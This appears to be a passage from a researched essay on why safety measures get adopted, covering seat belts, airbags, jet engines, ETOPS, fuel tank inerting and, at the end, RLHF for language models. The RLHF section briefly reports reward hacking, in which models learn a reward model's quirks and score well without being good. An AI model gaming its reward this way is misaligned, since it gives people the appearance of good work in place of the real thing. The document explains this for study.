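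Ronan also estimates that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. He bases this on Ford's belief that belts in all vehicles would halve the 40,000 annual road deaths, which assumes that everyone would have worn them. Lap belts, the kind Ford sold, cut the risk of death in the front seats of cars by 27%. If a fifth of front-seat occupants had worn them, which is more than did in the late 1970s, front-seat deaths in cars would have fallen by about 5%.

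### Fitting becomes compulsory

Seat belts sold in accessory shops were often faulty. Early in 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands and found that 26 failed to meet minimum standards, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Buyers could not have spotted most of these faults in a shop, and the Automobile Manufacturers Association had opposed an attempt to set a common standard.

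State governments acted before the federal government. In 1961 Wisconsin required lap belts at the outer front seats of all new cars sold there, and New York required anchorage points so that owners could add belts themselves. By 1964 about half the states had one kind of law or the other. American carmakers followed, fitting front lap belts to all their new cars by 1964 or 1965, eight or nine years after Ford and Chrysler first offered them as options. The federal standard that took effect on 1 January 1968 therefore mainly added belts at the remaining seats and, in most cars, separate shoulder belts in front.

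Volvo had fitted three-point belts, which join the lap and shoulder straps in one piece, as standard in Sweden since 1959 and in the United States since 1963. American carmakers instead installed a separate shoulder strap, and only about 15 to 25% of people who buckled the lap belt also fastened it. It took a federal rule to put the one-piece belt in the front outer seats of every car built from September 1973. People wore it at least as often as they had worn the lap belt alone, so one buckle now protected the chest as well as the hips. Kahane gives much of the credit to the retractor, a spool that made the belt easier to wear by letting the wearer lean forward in normal driving and locking only in a crash.

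### The interlock

Under the same rule, new cars from September 1973 had an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front outer seats had buckled up. Drivers could no longer ignore their belts without disabling the interlock.

The interlock requirement lasted less than 14 months. Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, and on 29 October 1974 the agency replaced the rule with one for a light and sound that warned an unbelted driver for four to eight seconds. The interlock had annoyed everyone who did not want to wear a belt, all at once, and had given carmakers nothing to sell. For car owners, who were also voters, the annoyance was a large burden compared with the few dollars the hardware cost.

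### Wearing becomes compulsory

Most people did not buckle up voluntarily. In the surveys Kahane compiled, use by drivers fell from 19% in 1976 to 11% in 1979 and stayed there until 1982, although nearly every car on the road had belts by then. The first national campaign to promote them, "Get It Together", began in the early 1980s, but use had risen only to 14% by 1984.

New York's law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect on 1 December 1984. New Jersey, Illinois and Michigan followed, and by 1987, 29 states had such laws, including the ten most populous. Carmakers campaigned for them through an industry coalition. They had a reason to, since belt laws put the burden on drivers, while NHTSA's July 1984 order for automatic protection, such as air bags, meant new equipment in every car.

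| Year | Front-seat belt use | Wearing laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 19% | None |
| 1982 | 11% | None |
| 1984 | 14% | First takes effect in December |
| 1985 | 21% | Spreading |
| 1986 | 37% | Spreading |
| 1987 | 42% | 29 states |
| 1994 | 58% | Nearly all states |
| 2004 | 80% | 49 states |
| 2012 | 86% | 49 states |
| 2025 | 91.3% | 49 states |

The figures up to 1991 cover drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones come from a national survey of drivers and front passengers, so small differences between the two periods mean little. But belt use tripled between 1984 and 1987 within the 19-city survey, while the belts themselves hardly changed, so the laws are by far the most likely cause.

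Belt laws don't explain the whole rise in use. Most states already had a law by 1990, yet use rose from 49% that year to 80% in 2004. Over those years the states stepped up enforcement and publicity, and more of them let police stop a car for an unfastened belt alone. Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia now allow this. Elsewhere, an officer must first have another reason to stop the car, except in New Hampshire, where adults may legally ride unbelted. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), use was 91.9% in the states that allow belt-only stops and 88.7% in the rest. States that choose stricter laws may also have drivers who are more willing to wear belts, so the three-point gap isn't a reliable measure of what enforcement adds.

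Seat belt use is still lower in pickup trucks (85.6% in 2025) than in vans and sport utility vehicles (93.3%). NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) found lower use in rear seats than in front seats.

People who don't wear seat belts make up a much larger share of deaths than of occupants. In 2024, 91.2% of people in front seats wore belts in daytime, but 39.7% of those killed there in daytime were unbelted. If unbelted people had the same crashes as everyone else, their share of these deaths would be between 15 and 19%, depending on whether one uses the belt's effect in cars or in light trucks. They must therefore have more crashes, or worse ones, so the people the law has failed to persuade would benefit most from belts. The National Safety Council puts the unbelted share of occupant deaths at 48.4% across all hours and all seats.

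### How much belts help

People who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully, so a simple comparison of belted and unbelted people exaggerates the effect of the belt. Kahane avoided this by comparing two people in the same car. He took fatal crashes from 1977 to 1985 in which there was a driver and a front passenger, and at least one of them died. Where neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.983. Where only the driver wore a three-point belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.489. Because the passengers in both groups were unbelted, their deaths show how severe the crashes were. The belt therefore reduced the driver's risk of death by

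1 − 0.489 / 0.983 = 50%

The same calculation for passengers gives about 41%. With data from later years and a correction for false reports, the overall figure for cars is 45%. The correction is needed because seat belt laws gave unbelted survivors a reason to tell police they had been belted, which pushed the apparent benefit above 60% from 1986 on. In light trucks the figure is 60%, partly because people in trucks are more often in rollovers, where belts keep them from being thrown out.

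Seat belts saved an estimated 14,955 lives in 2017, according to NHTSA. That benefit depends on carmakers installing belts and on people wearing them. A belt that reduces the risk of death by 45% saves very few people when 11% wear it, and it costs the carmaker the same to install however many people use it.

### The totals for all vehicle standards

Seat belts are one of dozens of devices that the federal motor vehicle safety standards cover. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that these devices prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019 alone. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), also from NHTSA, estimates that the equipment cost just over $1 trillion over those years, including the fuel that its weight used, and produced $17.3 trillion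 in benefits, both in 2019 dollars. Most of the benefit is the value placed on avoiding early death and lost quality of life. The economic losses avoided, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, come to $3.7 trillion, more than three times the cost.

NHTSA's announcement credits these gains to its standards, but the dollar totals include equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. The study separates the two.

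| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Installed voluntarily | Attributed to the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $464 billion | $586 billion |
| Benefit, including quality of life | $6.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about $14 | about $19 |

The equipment that firms would not have installed on their own was worth more to society per dollar than the equipment they chose. This is consistent with the adoption rule, because a carmaker counts only its own gains and costs. The comparison depends on the agency's judgement of what firms would have done without a rule. It also counts only the costs of equipment and fuel, leaving out publicity campaigns for belts and the time and annoyance of buckling up.

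### Air bags

An air bag needs no action from the person it protects, which made it attractive to regulators while so few people wore belts. Engineers had built prototypes by the early 1960s. NHTSA said in 1969 that it was considering a requirement for automatic protection, which it planned to enforce from January 1972. It then postponed or cancelled the date several times, partly because neither the industry nor the public supported the idea and partly because of the danger air bags posed to children.

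Few people could buy an air bag in those years. Ford fitted passenger bags to 831 Mercury Montereys in the 1972 model year, and General Motors fitted bags to 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas in the 1973 model year. All of these cars were for company employees or corporate fleets. The public bought 10,281 large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles with optional bags in the 1974 and 1975 model years. From 1976 to 1983, no carmaker offered an air bag on a new car in the United States.

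NHTSA's 1984 order required carmakers to phase in automatic protection for the front outer seats between September 1986 and September 1989, using either air bags or automatic belts. Some automatic belts ran on a motorised track along the roof and slid into place when the driver turned on the ignition. Others were attached to the door and wrapped around the occupant when it closed. Carmakers mostly chose belts, which were on 91% of the cars with automatic protection in the 1987 model year. In 1990, more than 70% of new cars still had them.

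But buyers soon showed that they preferred air bags to automatic belts. In mid-1988 Chrysler committed to replacing automatic belts with air bags over the next few years. By 1990 or 1991 every American carmaker had made a driver's bag standard on some of its popular models. Bags for both driver and passenger were on 5% of new cars in the 1992 model year, 58% in 1994 and 90% in 1995. By the 1997 model year, a year before the law required them, they were on every new car, and the industry was advertising a device it had resisted for over a decade.

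Kahane records the buyers' preference but not how much they would have paid for it, and that can't be worked out from the sales figures. Regulators no longer allowed carmakers to provide neither device, so a carmaker in 1990 had to compare the air bag with an automatic belt, which got in the customer's way on every trip while the bag stayed out of sight. Under the adoption rule, the extra cost of choosing the bag was much smaller than its full price, and any extra sales were a further reason to choose it.

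NHTSA also made air bags cheaper to adopt. Until the end of August 1993, it exempted the front passenger's seat from the rule in any car with a driver's bag, so a carmaker could install one bag and an ordinary passenger belt. In September 1993 the agency settled the dates by which all cars and light trucks must have two bags. The rush after that was partly preparation for a known deadline. Chrysler's decision came five years earlier and is better evidence that demand had changed.

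Early airbags could injure a child or small adult who was too close, a danger that customers could not see in the showroom. Some inflated at 200 miles an hour or more, partly because they had to protect unbelted dummies in a 30-mile-an-hour crash test. From March 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test so that carmakers could reduce the force. From September 2003 it phased in airbags that stay folded when a small child is in the seat, or inflate with less force.

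## Jet engine reliability and the protection of fuel tanks

Most car buyers could not judge the safety equipment they were paying for. Airlines are better judges, because they keep records of every engine failure and pay for the consequences. From the late 1950s they replaced piston airliners with jets, whose engines failed much less often, and no regulator required it. Forty years later, American airlines opposed fuel tank inerting, which fills the empty part of a tank with nitrogen-rich air so that the fuel vapour can't ignite. The equipment adds weight and uses fuel, and passengers never notice it.

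### Why airlines bought jets

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and Pan American began flying Boeing 707s across the Atlantic in October 1958. The 707 cruised at about 550 miles an hour, while the last large piston airliners flew at 350 at most, and it could carry roughly 50 percent more passengers. It therefore produced more than twice as many seat-miles (one seat flown one mile) per hour, which lowered the crew and aircraft cost of each seat-mile. Jets burned more fuel, but kerosene was cheaper than the high-octane petrol that piston engines needed.

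American manufacturers had stopped building large piston airliners by about 1959. Trans World Airlines retired its last one in 1967. Worldwide, Western-built jets made 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 8.3 million in 1975, according to Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

Jets were also more reliable because a turbine is simpler than a piston engine. The engines of the last large piston airliners had 18 or 28 cylinders each. At 2,500 revolutions a minute, each piston stopped and reversed 5,000 times a minute, while valves opened and closed and spark plugs fired in every cylinder. Any of these parts could wear out, crack or burn. In a jet engine, a compressor pushes air into a chamber where fuel burns continuously, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The main parts turn in one direction on a few bearings, and the fuel needs no spark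 once lit. The turbine blades are a weak point because heat slowly stretches them, but mechanics can inspect and replace them on a schedule.

When an engine fails, the airline can face a diversion, a repair far from its own workshops and a planeload of delayed passengers. Fewer failures therefore saved money as well as lives. Airlines would probably have bought jets for their speed alone, so the engines' reliability is a clear case of a bundled fix.

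The first jets also crashed in new ways. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 after repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal of their cabins. Early jet engines took several seconds to respond to the throttle, and pilots accustomed to propeller aircraft sometimes let a jet sink too fast to recover during the approach. Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives accident rates for each.

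| Generation | In service from | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Boeing 727, early 747s | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Boeing 757 and 767 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The rates for the two newer generations are averages for the ten years to 2025. The rates for the older two are the last ten-year averages before each generation fell below a million flights a year, around 1980 for the first and in the late 2000s for the second. Pilot training and air traffic control improved between those dates, so the table overstates how much the aircraft contributed. Better engines account for only part of the remaining improvement. Airbus credits navigation displays and ground-proximity warnings for an 87% fall in the rate of fatal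 crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, from the second generation to the third. It credits computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits for a 91% fall in fatal losses of control from the third to the fourth.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its own aircraft make 79% of fourth-generation flights. It left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Including that crash would raise the fourth generation's rate by less than 0.01, on a rough count of flights.

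### Permission to fly on two engines

Piston engines failed so often that people in the industry thought a long flight over water needed at least four, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. Regulators later kept twin-engine jets within an hour's flight of an airport at single-engine speed. Before 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had granted only a few exceptions, for 75 minutes at most, according to Australian Aviation's *ETOPS Comes of Age*. Outside the United States, airlines had flown twins over parts of the Indian Ocean under a 90-minute limit since 1976.

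Around 1980 Boeing's director of engineering, Dick Taylor, asked the FAA's Lynn Helms about an exemption for twin-engine airplanes. Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let them fly long routes over water. But in 1985 the agency began allowing such flights under a scheme called ETOPS (Extended Range Operation with Two Engine Airplanes). In a later proposal to rewrite the rules, the FAA (2003) explained that it had used its existing power to grant exceptions and had monitored the new flights closely.

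An airline could get permission to fly up to 75, 120 or 180 minutes from an airport. To qualify, it needed an approved combination of airframe and engine, experience with that aircraft and a low rate of in-flight shutdowns, whatever their cause. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association described one shutdown in 20,000 engine hours, or 0.05 per 1,000, as acceptable, and the limit tightened as the permitted distance grew, reaching 0.02 per 1,000 for 180 minutes. By about 2000 the fleet's rate was 0.01 per 1,000, according to Defense Daily. At that rate, an engine running day and night would average more than 11 years between shutdowns.

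The reason for tying distance to reliability is the risk that the second engine will fail before the aircraft lands. Let r be the number of shutdowns per engine hour, t the length of the flight in hours and d the number of hours to the nearest airport. If the two engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is roughly

2rt × rd

The first part is the chance that either engine stops during the flight, and the second is the chance that the other then stops on the way to the airport. Because the shutdown rate r appears in both, halving it cuts the risk by three-quarters. The table applies the formula to an eight-hour flight.

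| Distance from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | One engine stops | Both engines stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 flight in 1,250 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 52 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 208 million |

An aircraft that meets the stricter limit is therefore safer three hours from an airport than one that only just meets the looser limit is at two hours. The formula overstates the risk in one way, because an aircraft spends only part of its flight at the greatest distance from an airport. It understates the risk if both engines fail for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic repeating a mistake on each. For this reason, airlines flying under ETOPS try to avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines.

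### What the permission was worth

On 1 February 1985, TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris with permission to be up to 120 minutes from an airport on one engine, instead of the 60 minutes allowed under the old rule. A 767 covers roughly 460 miles an hour on one engine, and Gander in Newfoundland and Shannon in Ireland are about 1,970 miles apart. One hour's flying from each airport covers 920 miles in total and leaves a gap of more than 1,000 miles in the middle, so under the old rule the aircraft would have had to detour via Greenland and Iceland. Two hours from each covers 1,840 miles, and Iceland is close enough to the middle of the ocean to cover the rest.

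The alternative on the direct route was an aircraft with more engines, such as TWA's three-engine Lockheed TriStar. The 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the TriStar, which saved 49,000 pounds, or about 7,300 gallons, over a seven-hour crossing. At an assumed price of 80 cents a gallon, the saving was about $5,900 a flight. TWA spent $2.6 million on each 767 to meet the 120-minute requirements, so about 440 crossings would have repaid the cost, which would take 15 months at one crossing a day. Part of the saving came from the 767 being smaller, with fewer seats, but the smaller size was useful to an airline that could not fill a TriStar.

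The permission raised g in the adoption rule. Before 1985, an engine maker that reduced its shutdown rate from 0.05 to 0.02 saved its customers some repairs and diversions. Under ETOPS, the same reduction also let them fly routes that their competitors' twins could not. Airlines had the same reason to spend money on backup systems and more careful maintenance. In effect, the FAA let airlines that paid for more reliable equipment recover the money by flying shorter routes and burning less fuel.

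The FAA made the scheme permanent in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which also covered satellite telephones, cargo hold fires and loss of cabin pressure. AOPA reports that supporters argue twins on these routes are safer than aircraft with three or four engines, citing their extra backup systems, their maintenance and the lower accident rates of newer twins. The lower accident rates are weak evidence for ETOPS itself, because newer twins also have better cockpits than the aircraft they replaced.

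The scheme was possible because the FAA already had a ban whose removal was worth millions of dollars to airlines, and because engine shutdowns are common enough to count. Regulators could tell from a few years' records whether a type of aircraft was reliable enough to get permission. Fuel tank explosions are so rare that an airline could fly with a dangerous tank for decades without one.

### Explosions in fuel tanks

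Fuel vapour explodes only if it mixes with enough oxygen and meets a spark or flame. For decades, aircraft designers concentrated on keeping sparks out, but this sometimes failed. In December 1963, lightning ignited vapour in a tank on a Pan American 707 over Maryland, killing all 81 people on board. In *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the FAA counted 18 aircraft damaged or destroyed by fuel tank explosions since 1960.

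The centre tank, between the wings, is at greatest risk. On many Boeing and Airbus models it sits above the air-conditioning units, which heat it, and crews often leave it nearly empty when a flight doesn't need the fuel. The FAA estimated that the vapour in these heated tanks was flammable 12 to 24% of the time, depending on the model. A Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 with such a tank exploded on the ground at Manila in May 1990.

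On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Its air conditioning had run for a long time on the ground and heated the vapour in the centre fuel tank. In *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, attributed the crash to an explosion in that tank. Investigators could not be certain what ignited the vapour, but they thought a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent excess voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. According to Lopez, who reported on the findings for Flight International, the board also blamed the assumption that designers could prevent explosions solely by excluding sparks.

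On 13 December 1996, before its investigation ended, the NTSB asked the FAA to require changes that would stop airliners flying with explosive vapour in their tanks, and named nitrogen inerting as an option. As an interim measure, it suggested that airlines put cool fuel from the airport's underground tanks into the 747's centre tank before departure.

An inerting system takes compressed air from the engines, cools and filters it, and passes it through bundles of hollow fibres. Oxygen escapes through the fibre walls more easily than nitrogen, so the air that reaches the tank is mostly nitrogen. Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen. The FAA treats a tank as inert if its oxygen level is 12% or less at altitudes up to 10,000 feet, and the limit is slightly higher above that.

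### Twelve years to a rule

The FAA first tried to prevent sparks. It issued about 40 orders on fuel system safety, mostly about wiring, and in May 2001 published *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review*, which required manufacturers to show that their designs kept ignition sources out of tanks. Airlines had until December 2004 to add the resulting maintenance checks, but the FAA later moved that deadline to December 2008 (*Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension*, 2004).

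Inerting took longer because the early designs were expensive. In 2001, a draft report from an advisory committee that included industry representatives opposed nitrogen systems for the time being but recommended more research, according to Flight International. The Air Transport Association, the trade group for American airlines, cited the committee's work in its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* (2008) as proof that inerting was not worth its cost.

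Research that the FAA began in 1997 lowered the cost of reducing oxygen in fuel tanks. Military systems held oxygen to 9% to protect tanks from enemy fire. The FAA's tests showed that limiting it to 12% was enough to stop ignition by the weaker sparks from faulty wiring or lightning, so an airliner needed less nitrogen and could carry a smaller, simpler system. The agency flew a prototype on an Airbus A320 in 2003, announced in February 2004 that it would propose a rule, and published the proposal in November 2005. It approved Boeing's systems for the 747 in August 2005 and the 737 in December 2006.

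The final rule appeared on 21 July 2008, 12 years after the crash. It covered new aircraft and existing passenger aircraft built from 1992 onwards that had heated centre tanks. Airlines had to equip half of their existing fleet within six years and the rest within nine. The FAA then corrected the effective date, which put the final deadline in December 2017, 21 years after the NTSB's recommendation. The rule required tanks to be much less flammable but did not specify inerting, although that was the only such system fully developed for airliners.

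A columnist for the trade publication AIN (2011) called the delay "unfathomable" and compared it with the eight years it took to put a man on the moon. But NASA had a very large budget and did not have to show that the benefits of a moon landing justified the cost.

### Costs, benefits and the airlines' objections

The FAA estimated that, without new measures, aircraft with heated centre tanks would suffer one explosion per 100 million flight hours, and that the 2001 rule on ignition would prevent half of these. It estimated that inerting would then prevent about 1.5 further explosions on passenger aircraft by 2042. It valued each life at $5.5 million and added $292 million per explosion to account for people who would put off flying afterwards. The last two columns of the table show the totals divided by the number of aircraft.

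| Present value at 7%, 2007 dollars | Aircraft | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per aircraft | Cost per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing passenger aircraft | 2,732 | $271m | $438m | $99,000 | $160,000 |
| New passenger aircraft | 2,290 | $386m | $537m | $169,000 | $235,000 |
| New cargo aircraft | 88 | under $1m | $37m | under $12,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | 5,110 | $657m | $1,012m | $129,000 | $198,000 |

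The FAA's central estimate put the rule's costs at one and a half times its benefits. About half of the cost came after installation, from extra fuel, maintenance and replacement of the fibre units. The agency still judged the rule worthwhile because explosions are rare but have enormous consequences. The benefits would exceed the costs if, by 2012, inerting prevented the crash of a single aircraft carrying 190 people. In the FAA's simulations, the benefits exceeded the costs 26% of the time. The FAA also tried 18 combinations of assumptions about the value of a life, the discount rate and the success of the 2001 rule. The benefits exceeded the costs in three of them, all of which assumed that the 2001 rule would prevent only a quarter of explosions.

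The Air Transport Association asked the White House budget office in April 2008 to make the FAA withdraw the proposal. The association counted three explosions in heated centre tanks in 420 million flight hours, or one per 140 million. The FAA answered that its work on preventing ignition had made the later hours safer, so they should not count towards the original risk. Three events are too few to settle the matter, because by the usual formula for rare events they are consistent with a rate anywhere from one explosion per 48 million hours to one per 680 million.

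The larger disagreement was over how much the 2001 rule reduced risk. Both sides cited a study by Sandia National Laboratories. The Air Transport Association said Sandia had found a tenfold reduction, while the FAA said Sandia had judged the FAA's estimate of 50% reasonable. A tenfold reduction would lower the benefits of inerting to about $130 million, an eighth of its cost.

The FAA's best evidence was a list of hazards that the manufacturers' reviews had missed. A loose screw in an A320's fuel pump could fall into the motor and cause a spark. A Boeing 777 had flown for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the bay that held its hot brakes. In May 2006 a wing tank on a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground at Bangalore after mechanics had fitted protective sleeves to its wiring, and early information suggested that the sleeves had worn through. These cases make a 90%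 success rate for the 2001 rule hard to believe, although they don't show that 50% is right.

Critics also warned that nitrogen could suffocate mechanics. An industry group had predicted 24 to 81 such deaths between 2005 and 2020. Judging from the FAA's figures, inerting would prevent about 180 deaths by 2042. The agency rejected the group's prediction because it was based on deaths in very different places, including a nursing home where someone had connected nitrogen to the oxygen supply. The FAA added warning signs to the access panels.

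An airline deciding for itself would have had less reason to install inerting than the FAA's figures suggest, because some of the $292 million in lost bookings would fall on other airlines and insurance would cover much of its own loss. Boeing promised to build inerting into all its new aircraft, but the FAA did not consider this sufficient because airlines could have switched the systems off. Airbus told the agency that no regulation required it to develop such a system and that it had not committed to developing one, but by November 2006, a year after the proposal, it was doing so.

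### The two timelines

ETOPS took about five years from Boeing's first approach to the first flights. Fuel tank inerting took nearly 12 years from the NTSB's recommendation to a rule, and another nine to reach existing aircraft.

The gap in adoption time is smaller if measured from when a working fix existed. Large new airliners switched to jets or turboprops within about seven years of the Comet. Inerting took about seven years to go from a 2003 prototype to being required in new aircraft around 2010. Most of the difference came earlier, while the industry and the FAA argued over whether inerting was worth developing for airliners. Military aircraft already had it, so an airline willing to pay for a heavier system could have started much sooner.

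The comparison is also unequal because the FAA's own central estimate was that inerting would cost more than its benefit to society. Dual master cylinders, by contrast, were cheap for the lives they saved, yet carmakers were slow to fit them without pressure. Airlines that rejected inerting may have reached the same conclusion as a careful regulator using average figures. Their refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that firms reject worthwhile fixes, though it shows that they don't volunteer for expensive ones.

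The FAA did try to give airlines something in return. It offered an extra year for retrofits to airlines that agreed to use cool air from a ground supply at the gate, which keeps the centre tank from heating up. It also asked whether airlines could save money by leaving out the voltage suppressors that its earlier orders had led them to fit to fuel gauges. Qantas expected a significant saving, but most other respondents expected little or none.

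## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Like the jet engine and unlike fuel tank inerting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave its adopters something customers wanted. It turned language models from programs that continued a text into assistants that did what people asked, but its effect on safety was mixed.

### How the method works

In a stage called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. The model can then continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. OpenAI's GPT-3 responded with requests for three other stories. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3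 after RLHF, wrote the story about the frog.

In RLHF, people usually start by writing good answers to sample requests, and developers train a language model to produce similar ones. The model then writes several answers to each of a larger set of requests, and people rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

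The reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person chose B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The reward model only estimates what people like, and a language model can learn to write answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

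r − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are the model's chance of writing this answer now and its chance of writing it before the reinforcement stage. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3 times β, which developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human preference comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the language model was partly learning that reward model's quirks.

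### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a reward function scores the results. Programmers normally write this function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, pointed out that this is hard for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If the function is badly written, a program can score highly without doing what the programmer meant. The paper linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. Two of the researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, later helped to define the alignment tax.

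They solved this by learning the reward function from people's choices. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the one that better fitted a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds. With 30 minutes to five hours of human time per task, the programs learned most tasks without access to the real score, and people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the real score. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which the team could not see how to write a reward function by hand.

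The researchers also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the program learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward function. The same problem appears in language models.

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers used the method to train language models to continue texts in a particular style and to summarise texts, eventually whole books. OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT, which had to handle whatever customers typed.

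### InstructGPT's design and results

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly for their ability to recognise and respond to sensitive requests. It used about 13,000 requests for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement stage. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Nearly half were for generated text, such as a story, and about an eighth were open questions.

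The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. The table compares InstructGPT and GPT-3 at the same size, except where noted.

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
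| Contractors' preference | InstructGPT preferred 85% of the time |
| The same, after giving GPT-3 sample answers to imitate | InstructGPT preferred 71% of the time |
| Invented information when working only from a supplied text | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to questions that invite common errors | About twice as often |
| Toxic output when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
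| Toxic output with no such instruction | No advantage |
| Toxic output when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Bias about gender and other groups | No significant improvement |

(The figures for invented information and toxicity cover InstructGPT models generally.)

Training this better product took little extra computation. The largest InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the imitation stage and 60 for the reinforcement stage, together 1.8% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) Leike's guess of 5 to 20% was a share of GPT-3's total development cost, so most of his figure was probably for staff, contractors and experiments. On customers' requests, RLHF improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did.

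There was still an alignment tax, as the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation after the reinforcement stage. The team greatly reduced this drop in performance by mixing in further training on ordinary text, although the model still lagged on a few tests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and presented their results as good news for RLHF because its tax was low.

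The team also acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of the contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who supplied the requests. They warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

### When the tax turned negative

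A month later, Anthropic published results that strengthened the commercial case. Bai and colleagues trained models of different sizes with RLHF and compared them with the originals on seven standard language tests, including general knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Small models did much worse after training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did about the same as the originals when given worked examples first, and better without them on every test except one on trivia.

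Models already trained on computer code also got better at programming when the team applied RLHF using ordinary conversation, probably because they had become better at following instructions. The team concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". Using only sample conversations, Askell and colleagues had earlier found a similar reversal with model size.

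The reversal did not eliminate the alignment tax in every case. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that one model performed much worse on a large set of language tasks than its starting version. Using different rewards for different kinds of request reduced the loss. Bai and colleagues had warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Companies selling large models therefore had the strongest commercial reason to use RLHF.

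### Adoption and later methods

OpenAI's customers were already using InstructGPT when the paper appeared in March 2022. Anthropic's assistant came next, followed later that year by DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's LaMDA, another 2022 model, learned from human ratings but did not use reinforcement learning. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls RLHF the most widely used framework for fitting language models to human preferences, and attributes much of ChatGPT's success to it and related methods. No law had required companies to adopt it.

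Developers have since simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new/old probability of the rejected answer)])

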